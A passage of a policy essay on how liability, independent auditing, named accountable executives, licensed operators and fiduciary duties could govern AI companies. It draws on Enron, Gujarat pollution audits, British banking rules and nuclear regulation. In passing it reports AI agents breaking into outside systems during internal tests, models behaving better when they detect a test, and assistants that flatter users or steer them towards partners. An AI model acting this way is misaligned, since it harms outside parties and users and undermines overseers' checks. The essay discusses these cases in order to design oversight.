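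The European Union has gone further on product liability but not on negligence. It abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues report, so negligence claims still depend mainly on each country's law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. People can claim for injuries and some damage to property or data without proving that the maker was negligent. If a case is too technical for them to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can in some circumstances presume either one. The rules cover only products that have been put on the market or into service, and only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used them against OpenAI.

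### Proposals to change it

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. American courts already apply it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are reluctant to add new ones. Courts also rarely apply it to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it. The rule would therefore fit a hacking test inside a laboratory better than a model that customers already use.

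Supporters of strict liability say that it makes companies use what they know about preventing accidents, since they will pay for any that happen. Choi objects that this fails if companies do not know how to prevent accidents at reasonable cost, because they would then just be paying a penalty for developing AI. People who think AI is not ready for release might welcome that penalty, but it could also discourage products that do far more good than harm.

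Strict liability does not help if the company can't pay. Lawmakers could require companies to insure against harms larger than their assets, so that they pay in advance for at least part of the risk. But a fair premium for a 0.1% annual chance of a trillion-dollar accident would be $1 billion a year, and no insurer could pay the claim. Insurers therefore insist on a limit to what they cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined compulsory insurance for American nuclear power with a cap on liability. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap limits what the industry pays but not how much harm an accident can do, so something else has to deter the largest accidents.

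Legislatures could also specify what reasonable care requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest duties to test models for dangerous behaviour, install working safeguards and protect the most dangerous models from theft. A law could require companies to record the risks they find and could count those records in the companies' favour, which would reduce the temptation to avoid looking for risks. Of the proposals here, specific duties best fit the medical evidence, because doctors responded more clearly to higher standards than to the threat of larger damages.

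Some companies may ask for immunity from lawsuits in return for meeting such duties. Immunity would make their costs more predictable, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that it would remove much of the incentive to do more than the rules require. If a cheaper or better safeguard appeared the next year, a company could ignore it until the legislature changed the law, much as the tug owners went without radios.

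## Auditors, named executives and licensed operators

If a law requires an AI company to test its models, someone has to run the tests and someone else has to check the results. A legislature could give legal duties to those few people instead of licensing every developer. The rules for engineers' seals, financial auditors, senior bankers and nuclear reactor operators work this way.

Under a narrow licensing scheme, nobody would have to decide whether everyone who prepares training data counts as an AI engineer, and a regulator could watch 200 people much more closely than 20,000. But the scheme would depend heavily on whether those 200 people are secure enough to say no.

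### Financial auditors after Enron

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. An auditor who objected would have risked losing the firm about $52 million a year in fees.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it easier for auditors to object to a company's accounts. The company still pays the audit firm, but a committee of its independent directors now hires the firm and sets the fee, so executives no longer choose who checks their figures. The firm may not sell that client most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must hand over to a colleague after five years.

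The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban firms and individuals. Public companies fund it through a compulsory fee, so its inspectors do not depend on the auditors for money. The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, but it publishes criticisms of a firm's general quality control only if the firm has not fixed the problem within a year.

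Audits of a company's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, are the closest match to what an AI auditor would do. Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors reported more faults in these audits, auditors told more clients that their controls were inadequate. They also found more of these adverse opinions among clients whose accounts were wrong, so the auditors were not just protecting themselves by giving everyone adverse opinions. Audit fees also rose.

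Some foreign governments do not let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* reports that foreign auditors the PCAOB can inspect do better audits than those it cannot, though countries that refuse inspection may differ in other ways. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once public oversight had begun, presumably because they trusted the figures more. Leuz discloses in an earlier summary of the work, *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2015), that he advised the PCAOB and that Gipper was a research fellow there.

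Inspection has not made audits reliable. In 2023 the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits it inspected, although it deliberately picks many of the riskier ones. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Its staff had improved the paperwork for those audits after the fact.

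### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Sarbanes-Oxley left companies paying their own auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when they don't.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. On paper, the auditors were a well-run profession. Each team of four needed degrees in relevant sciences and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The state could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

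But each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try a different system. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants and made four changes there:

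- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

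Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a plant that barely passed attracted less attention than one with very low readings. The new system cut false passes by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not just the result of choosing more honest auditors.

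The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst readings. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

The Gujarat study is unusually good evidence because the researchers assigned plants at random and measured pollution as well as paperwork. It weakens the case that qualifications will keep auditors honest. The auditors already had certificates they could lose, but many still filed false readings while the plants paid them and hardly anyone checked their work.

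The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks. Higher pay without rechecks would leave room for bribes. Gujarat made random assignment and rechecking its normal system in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

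Even a modest rate of rechecking is likely to reach some of the work of an auditor who cheats repeatedly. If an auditor faked the readings on ten visits and each visit had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, inspectors would have an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of them.

Pollution is easier to audit than AI safety because it can be measured in standard units and compared with a legal limit. An AI auditor could still check some definite things, such as whether agents in a hacking test can reach the internet. A second team could repeat the auditor's test on an exact copy of the model, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. But a model may behave better if it detects a test, much as a factory can run its filters only on the day of an audit. The second team should therefore also read the records of the model's ordinary use.

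Those records can contain incidents that the company has missed. O'Sullivan reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's repository of healthcare data in June 2026, and that OpenAI said it did not discover the break-in until August. An outsider reading a random sample of June's logs might have found it sooner.

### Britain's senior managers

An auditor can report that a company's controls are weak, but an executive has to fix them. After the 2008 financial crisis, British bankers could often avoid blame by saying that a committee had made the decision or that nobody had told them about the problem. The regulator at first fined only one executive of the failed bank HBOS, its head of corporate lending.

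In 2016 Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks, and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve a person before she takes a role such as chief executive or chief risk officer. She files a statement of what she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can fine or ban her, provided they show she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had originally meant to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the requirement before the regime began.

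American law relies more on having executives sign for their company's accounts. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years, but prosecutors must prove that the executive knew they were false. The first chief executive to stand trial under this provision, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, said that his subordinates had hidden a $2.7 billion fraud from him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005. Ignorance is a weaker defence in Britain, because regulators can ask what the manager should have done to find out.

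In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many customers out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. One regulator also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB properly checked whether its main supplier was ready.

OpenAI's leaders made a similar mistake when they restarted their tests on 7 July without learning what one team had seen in May. Under a British-style rule, one named executive would have been responsible for restarts. A regulator could have asked what she did to find out, so she would have had a good reason to question every team before agreeing to restart.

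In the regime's best-known early case, Barclays chief executive Jes Staley tried in 2016 to identify a whistleblower who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior colleague Staley had hired. The regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, but he kept his job.

It's hard to say how well the regime works. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on behaviour. Firms have reasons to tell their regulator this, and the evaluation had no comparison group. The regulators have penalised few people, which could mean that managers have become more careful or that cases are hard to prove. In July 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's burden on firms, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer roles.

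A bank can still dismiss a senior manager who says no too often, although it must tell the regulators that she has left. Chief risk officers have more protection, because a bank needs its board's approval to remove one. A similar rule at an AI company would stop the chief executive from firing the head of safety on his own, but it would not protect her if the board agreed with him.

### Reactor operators and their industry's inspectors

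An American nuclear plant always has a licensed operator in the control room when an alarm goes off, whereas executives are rarely there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets only licensed operators work a reactor's controls. Candidates take a written exam and a practical test, which is held partly in a simulator that copies the control room. Operators repeat the practical test every year. They have the authority to shut the reactor down if they think it is unsafe. The NRC can fine them, or suspend or revoke their licences.

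The crew on duty at Three Mile Island in March 1979 were licensed. They cut the flow of emergency cooling water because a misleading instrument reading made them think the reactor had too much, and part of its core melted. Operators in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, with little harm. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer then wrote memos asking for clearer instructions, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident found that candidates could fail the emergency procedures section of the licensing exam and still pass overall.

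Later that year the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. INPO's teams, which include staff from rival plants, visit each site about every two years and rate it. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the chief executives of all the nuclear companies, and the industry's mutual insurer charges poorly rated plants more. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that this pressure works because a serious accident at any plant would threaten every company.

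INPO was less effective without a regulator's backing. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators there were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning assessment, after which the president resigned and the chairman retired early. The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and dozens of operators up to $1,000 each.

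In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 2000s it usually had none. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC's rules also became stricter and the companies gained experience.

One of those stricter rules would suit AI companies well. On 22 February 1983, the automatic shutdown system failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey. Nobody noticed, because an operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment. The plant restarted, and the system failed again three days later. The NRC then required every plant to have a written procedure for investigating unplanned shutdowns, specifying who could approve a restart and on what evidence. OpenAI had no effective check of this kind in July 2026, when repairing a server also erased the agents' message board.

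AI companies could adopt the simulator too. An examiner could replay the security alarm of 27 June for people who run hacking tests, and see who stops the test and who asks the right questions before letting it continue. AI systems change much faster than control rooms, so candidates would need new scenarios every few months.

A reactor operator's licence covers a particular plant and ends when she leaves the company, so it gives her less independence than a doctor's licence. Federal law partly makes up for this by protecting nuclear workers who refuse to do something illegal, if they have told their employer why it is illegal. The NRC can also penalise a company that retaliates. An AI operator would need similar protection, or the company could replace her with someone who seldom stopped a test.

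An INPO for AI would face more difficulties than the original. Most American power companies had local monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers. No American regulator has clear power to stop an AI company's internal tests, whereas the NRC could shut down a reactor.

### What six AI companies have promised

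On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, including for unintended access to other computer systems. An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. A committee of independent directors should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

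The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies then agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have the directors' committee meet by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

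The auditors may therefore start a month before there are standards to audit against. If they help to write the standards, they will later be judging their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about evaluators who assess controls they helped to design, and objects that the accord does not define who may do an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, but her criticism looks right when the accord is compared with older systems.

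| | Gujarat before the experiment | Gujarat's experiment | American public companies | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | Independent directors | The company |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed price | The company | The company |
| Who rechecks the work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | The PCAOB | Nobody named |
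| Penalty for a bad audit | Loss of certificate, rarely a real threat | Lower pay, and a greater risk of losing the certificate | Fines and bans | None specified |

The way auditors are chosen and paid under the accord most resembles Gujarat's old system. AI auditors might still be more honest than Gujarat's were, since they have reputations to protect and journalists watching them. But a company could legitimately hire the most lenient auditor, or give a strict one a narrow task. Desai notes that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

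None of the dated commitments gives an auditor the right to read a company's logs or question its staff in private. Staff may hesitate to volunteer information after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom says the company objected to how he communicated with an outside evaluator. The commitments also do not protect the head of the internal team, whom the company can presumably dismiss like any other employee.

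The companies could fix much of this without waiting for Congress. According to Mascellino, they have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They could use those meetings to set up a common fund that pays every auditor a fixed fee. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations have the skill to test the most capable models and some of them already work for the companies. It would be easier to have a government body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, repeat a random fifth of each auditor's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

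President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. If a company hired a lenient auditor or missed a deadline, it might suffer some bad publicity.

### Britain's AI assurance profession

The British government has started with the qualifications of people who work in AI assurance, which is the independent testing, auditing and certification of AI systems and the organisations that build them. In a 2025 roadmap, the government planned a consortium to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need, as a basis for certifying them later. It also promised an £11 million fund for new testing methods.

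BCS leads the consortium, which brings together government, industry, standards bodies and practitioners. According to O'Sullivan, BCS deputy president Emma Logan said in her September speech that the field is still developing its career routes and that people use the word "assurance" in different ways. She argued that organisations still badly want assurance. Boards want to know whether the AI they are buying is safe, and businesses want to know whether they can trust suppliers' claims.

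In the BCS's 2026 survey, 35% of members called AI the biggest skills gap and seven in ten put it in their top three. They described shortages in skills from building agents to questioning what a system produces. The survey supports more training in general, but it is little help in estimating how many assessors Britain needs.

In the United States, accountants have begun to move into AI auditing. The accountants' association AICPA and the start-up AIUC offer a package that combines an established type of report on a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai calls this a promising step, and argues that AI audits need both people who understand how models behave and people experienced in assessing an organisation's controls.

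A certificate for AI assessors may attract more candidates than the American software engineering exam did, since customers would have a reason to ask for it. It would help an AI company find a competent auditor. But polluters in Gujarat had to choose from a list of certified auditors, and they could still pick one who would give them a favorable report.

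## A duty of loyalty from AI companies to their users

Gujarat's auditors were supposed to protect the public but earned their fees from the factories. A company that runs an AI assistant can have a similar conflict of interest. Someone who asks the assistant which hotel to book, or whether to leave her husband, expects advice that serves her interests. The company may earn more if she books with one of its partners or keeps talking. Several scholars therefore want AI companies to owe their users a duty of loyalty like the one lawyers owe their clients.

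### Why some advisers are fiduciaries

Fiduciary duties exist because people can't easily monitor those they entrust with power. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, explains why simpler remedies often fail. A client can't write instructions for every possible event, and an expert who may only follow instructions is not much use. The client often can't supervise the expert either, because she hired him for skills she lacks. Results are also an unreliable guide to how well he did his job. If her house sells for very little, the estate agent may have been lazy or the market may have fallen.

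Paying for results only partly helps. In Sitkoff's example, an estate agent on a 5% commission could raise the price of a house by $1,000 with $100 worth of extra effort. He would earn only $50 more, so he wouldn't make the effort.

Fiduciary law lets an adviser use his judgement and lets the client challenge it afterwards. Trustees, lawyers and company directors are fiduciaries automatically, and courts sometimes add others case by case. In *Burdett v. Miller* (1992), a federal appeals court treated an investment adviser as a fiduciary because he had presented himself as expert and trustworthy, and his client could not check his advice.

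Users of AI assistants are in much the same position as that client, and may find it even harder to check the help they get. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on AI agents, which act very fast, at huge scale and for reasons nobody can fully interpret.

A duty of loyalty covers conduct that a duty to avoid injury would miss. Boine retells the story of the retailer Target, whose analysts worked out which customers were pregnant. Those customers disliked coupons that revealed this, so Target hid the pregnancy-related coupons among irrelevant ones, such as coupons for wine glasses, and the customers then used them. A negligence claim would fail because nobody was injured, but a duty of loyalty to customers would have forbidden what Target did.

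### How loyalty deters

A fiduciary must normally avoid conflicts of interest, or disclose them fully and get the beneficiary's consent. If she breaks this rule, she may have to give up whatever she gained, even if the beneficiary lost nothing. Suppose a trustee buys land from the trust at its full value of $100,000 and resells it for $150,000. The beneficiary can claim the $50,000 profit.

Kelly (2022), in *On Disgorgement and Punitive Damages in Trust Law*, explains why beneficiaries can choose between compensation and the fiduciary's profit after a breach. Compensation deters breaches that cost the beneficiary more than the fiduciary gains, and forfeiting the profit deters those where the fiduciary gains more. Contract law mostly limits the remedy to compensation, so a party can sometimes break a promise, pay for the damage and still profit. A trustee can be made to forfeit that profit,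 and so has to ask permission before taking a profitable opportunity.

According to a case note by the law firm Severson, a beneficiary who claims a fiduciary's secret profits also has to prove only roughly how much money came in. The burden of proof then shifts to the fiduciary, who must prove any expenses she wants to deduct. This rule is sensible because she has the records.

Forfeiture is too weak, however, when breaches are hard to detect. Suppose an adviser can earn a secret $10,000 commission by recommending a bad investment, and the client has a 20% chance of finding out and winning in court. If the client wins, the adviser hands over the $10,000. Otherwise she keeps it, so disloyalty earns her $8,000 on average.

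The court would have to take $50,000 to remove the temptation, because a 20% chance of paying that much costs her $10,000 on average. In general, the payment must equal the gain divided by the chance that she is held liable.

| Chance of liability | Average profit from the breach if she only forfeits $10,000 | Payment that would remove the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $10,000 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $20,000 |
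| 20% | $8,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $9,500 | $200,000 |

Kelly argues for multiplying payments in this way when fiduciaries may escape liability. Courts traditionally refused to award punitive damages against trustees, but many American states now allow them, especially for egregious breaches. A judge would struggle to estimate the chance of detection, but even a rough multiplier would deter more than none. An adviser may also lose her reputation or licence, so the table overstates how tempting disloyalty is for a professional with a career to protect.

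### From information fiduciaries to fiduciary AI

The law professor Jack Balkin applied these ideas to technology companies in 2014. Balkin (2015) defines an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties towards another person's information because of their relationship. He had companies such as Facebook and Google in mind. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020), he lists duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, and says that they must "run with the data", so that anyone who receives the data from the company is bound too. For example, if a company learned from a user's messages that she was deep in debt, it could not use that information to sell her an overpriced loan, or pass it to a lender who would.

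*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) considers whether a loyal company should obey its users or act in their best interests. The difference matters for AI because a user may ask for something she will regret. For example, an e-mail provider obeys a user if it deletes her messages as soon as she asks, but it arguably serves her better if it keeps them for a few days in case she pressed the wrong button.

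This example comes from Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, who turn fiduciary law into a procedure for engineers. Applied to an AI system that advises hospital patients, its six steps would look roughly like this:

1. Establish the context: health care, with its purposes, roles and rules.
2. Identify the beneficiaries: the patients, and not the staff who operate the system.
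3. Assess what is in the patients' best interests.
4. Decide how to combine those interests when patients' needs conflict, without favouring anyone for the hospital's benefit.
5. Check that the system serves those interests and not the hospital's or the developer's.
6. Check that it is as careful as medicine requires.

The third step is probably the hardest. Engineers often infer what people want from what they do, but someone who watches videos until three in the morning may wish she hadn't. Many goals can explain the same behaviour, and identifying the right one is harder when people behave irrationally. Benthall and Shekman suggest combining data on behaviour with legal standards of what a reasonable person would want. Trust law has similarly adopted modern portfolio theory as a general standard for prudent investment.

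They don't claim that following the procedure guarantees compliance with the law, since a court could still find the company disloyal. The procedure is useful mainly because it makes engineers decide whom the system serves before they choose what to train it to do.

### Lange's four duties

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange applies fiduciary theory to assistants that people use for weeks or months. He argues that a fiduciary duty depends on an undertaking to act in another person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. He accepts that power alone isn't enough, since employers have power over their staff without being their fiduciaries. A company can undertake to act in a user's interest through the design of its assistant as well as in a contract. If it builds an assistant that seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user,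 it invites her to rely on it, regardless of the terms of service.

Lange derives four duties from this relationship and several practical measures from each duty. The table gives one measure for each.

| Duty | What the company must do | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Put the user's interests ahead of its own and other people's | Separate the teams that pursue engagement from those that decide how the assistant treats users |
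| Care | Find out how the assistant affects users, and respond competently | Monitor conversations in aggregate for harm that builds up slowly |
| Candour | Tell users what they need to know to protect themselves | Announce important changes in advance and explain them |
| Good faith | Change the assistant only for purposes that fit the relationship | Record the reasons for each important change so that others can review them |

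His main example of disloyalty is training an assistant to keep people engaged. Companies commonly train models partly on ratings from people, who tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The model learns to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. This can happen even if the company does not intend to exploit anyone, but a company that earns money by keeping users has a reason to leave the flattery in or encourage it.

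Lange distinguishes between three measures a company might use to train its AI. If a tutoring company rewards its assistant for how much pupils learn, it has no conflict of interest. If it rewards the assistant for pupils' satisfaction, the measure is imperfect, but this is a matter of competence unless the company knows the measure is failing and keeps it to avoid losing customers. If it rewards the assistant for keeping pupils subscribed, it has a conflict of interest. Lange considers this a breach of loyalty even if no pupil suffers, just as a trustee may not invest the trust's money in her own business even if the investment does well.

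A fiduciary must eliminate such a conflict if possible. If she can't, she must keep it from influencing her decisions, and if that fails too, she must stop the activity. Besides separating the teams, Lange recommends independent review of training, records of why the company made each decision affecting users, and identifiable people accountable for those decisions. He admits that this is harder than in finance. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas an assistant trained for engagement has the company's interest built into its answers.

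If taken seriously, this duty would require some companies to withdraw their main product until they could train it differently. The independent review matters most because few companies would reach that conclusion by themselves, and a company could easily move its engagement team to another floor without changing anything else.

The evidence for candour is more direct. Lange cites research on the companion app Replika, which found that the share of posts about mental health in a community of its users rose roughly fivefold after an undisclosed update changed how the app behaved. Advance notice would have let users prepare for the change or leave, though it might not have prevented the distress.

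### AI agents that shop and book

A disloyal AI assistant can do more damage once it can spend its user's money. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), proposes a duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy AI agents for consumers. One of its examples is Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, which can buy products from other websites for a shopper. Amazon doesn't tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. The brief shows that Amazon has an incentive to steer shoppers toward its own products, but not that it does so.

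Under the proposal, companies would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees;
- not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

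The duty would apply only when an agent acts on a user's behalf, and only to the delegated task. Genasci Smith and colleagues want to start with fields like finance and health care, where fiduciary duties are already familiar.

They think this needs legislation. Agency law, the common law on people who act for others, requires the client to control the agent's actions more directly than users control an AI company's. Lange relies on the more flexible test that courts sometimes use for relationships of trust, as in *Burdett*. He may be right in principle, but a company can't easily plan around a duty that a court might find later. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, says that developers currently owe end users no fiduciary duty. It adds that product liability won't fill the gap, because a product can be safe and work as designed while serving the company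 at the user's expense.

Private lawsuits would enforce the duty badly. Suppose an AI travel agent steers five million bookings to a partner's hotels, which costs each traveller $30 and earns the company $20 per booking. The travellers lose $150 million in total, but few would notice and none would sue over $30. A class action could combine their claims if somebody discovered the steering. Even then, forfeiting the $100 million gain would only put the company back where it started. If the company had a 20% chance of being held liable, the payment would have to be $500 million to cancel out the expected gain.

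Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want regulators involved, and propose that companies report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would have the Commission register providers of AI agents. The Act would also forbid agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment. It was still a discussion draft in August.

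### Shareholders and the business model

The law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen object to the whole approach. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they fear that it would make people complacent about the power of large platforms and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. Their *Symposium*, an introduction to a debate about the article, sets out the main problems. Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, so it has little economic reason to put users first. Unlike a doctor, who needs to know a patient's secrets to treat him, Facebook collects users' secrets because they are valuable.

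They also worry that calling such a company a fiduciary would make its business model look legitimate. A company could describe itself as its users' trusted guardian, keep its targeted advertising and argue that it needed no further regulation.

Balkin replied in 2020 that fiduciary duties to users are fully consistent with the duties managers owe to shareholders. Khan and Pozen had understood him to rule out dismantling Facebook's advertising model, but he wrote that his proposal would transform existing business models. He also said it was no substitute for competition law. In return for legal immunity for what their users post, he wanted platforms to accept fiduciary duties, work with competing services and let regulators inspect their algorithms.

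Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, argues that a duty of loyalty to users would not conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so if the law required loyalty to users, they could not breach that duty to make more money. A director who knowingly did so could be personally liable to the company. Financial firms have owed duties to clients for years, and Tuch reports that neither courts nor the firms have found any conflict with shareholders' rights. *Corporate Law’s Duty of Data Loyalty* goes further and argues that Delaware company law already contains a duty of loyalty over data.

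Tuch makes the stronger legal argument. He does less to answer the economic objection, because a company that loses money by being loyal will look for the narrowest reading of its duty and lobby to keep it narrow. How much this matters for an AI company depends on who pays it. A company funded by subscriptions has a weaker conflict of interest than Facebook, though it still gains when users find it hard to leave. If it also takes money from advertisers or shops, Khan and Pozen's objection applies almost unchanged.

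Their worry about legitimacy is harder to test. Lange shares it and warns that companies might adopt his measures for show or use them to argue against stronger rules.

### What fiduciary rules did to financial advice

Finance offers some evidence on whether a duty of loyalty changes what companies sell. American investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty in every state, but brokers have owed one only in some. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), by Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi, uses a large financial company's records to compare sales of annuities, which are insurance products that provide retirement income, on either side of state borders where the brokers' duty differs.

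Customers bought annuities with risk-adjusted returns about 0.25 percentage points a year higher where brokers owed them a fiduciary duty. Over 20 years, a $100,000 investment grows by about $13,000 more at 5.25% a year than at 5%. The researchers concluded that the duty directly restrained bad advice, so its effects went beyond the higher costs and adviser closures that critics often describe as the main effects of fiduciary rules.

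In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2020), Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied a national rule by looking at variable annuities, whose value depends on underlying investments. Insurers paid brokers commissions that ranged from nothing to more than 10% of the customer's investment, and tended to pay more for annuities with higher expenses. Sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to customers'.

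In 2016, the Department of Labor finalised a rule to make brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%, and insurers offered relatively more low-expense ones. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018. Because the rule was national, there were no unaffected states to compare with, so other market changes may explain part of the fall. The border comparison doesn't have this weakness, and the two studies found effects in the same direction.

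The insurers' response is encouraging for AI because it suggests that a duty on the seller can change what the manufacturer designs. But an annuity's expenses are written down, so a court can compare them with those of a cheaper product, and nobody publishes similar figures for the harm that an AI's flattery does. The same duty would probably work better on an agent that books hotels than on a companion that discourages its user from seeing her friends. Both studies measured effects on customers, so they don't show whether a duty of loyalty protects anyone else.

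### People who are not users

A duty of loyalty would directly help protect users from manipulation by an AI assistant. A company that had to monitor conversations for harm that builds slowly might notice that its assistant was feeding some users' delusions, which those users would struggle to notice themselves. Records of why the company changed the assistant's training would also make it harder for an executive to have the assistant quietly favour a political candidate.

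Many of the worst accidents would hurt people other than the AI company's users. For example, the duty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, because no user had delegated anything to the agents.

Even for a product on sale, the duty covers only the part of the harm that falls on users. The company in the earlier example had a 1% chance of a $100 million accident, but its own expected loss was only $100,000, too little to justify spending $200,000 on prevention. If its users would bear $5 million of the remaining damage, a perfectly enforced duty to them would add $50,000 to the company's expected loss, and prevention would still cost more than it saved the company. If users would bear $50 million, the duty would add $500,000, enough to justify the spending.

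Loyalty can also conflict with other people's safety, because an agent that always put its user first would help even with requests that harm others. A user might have her agent reserve tables at five restaurants and cancel four of them an hour before dinner. That may be legal and suit her, but the restaurants would suffer if thousands of users did it. A more dangerous user might want help finding weaknesses in a former employer's computers.

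Human fiduciaries' duties have limits for this reason. An American lawyer may not help a client commit fraud. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking a confidence. Courts and professions took many years to work out these limits, and a duty of loyalty for AI companies would need its own.

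Lange's definition of loyalty forbids a company to put third parties' interests ahead of the user's, which on its own would make refusals hard to justify. But he leaves companies wide freedom over an assistant's original design, so an assistant that refuses from the start to help with hacking is not disloyal. Companies may also change an assistant later to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect third parties, as long as that is the real reason and they tell users about it.

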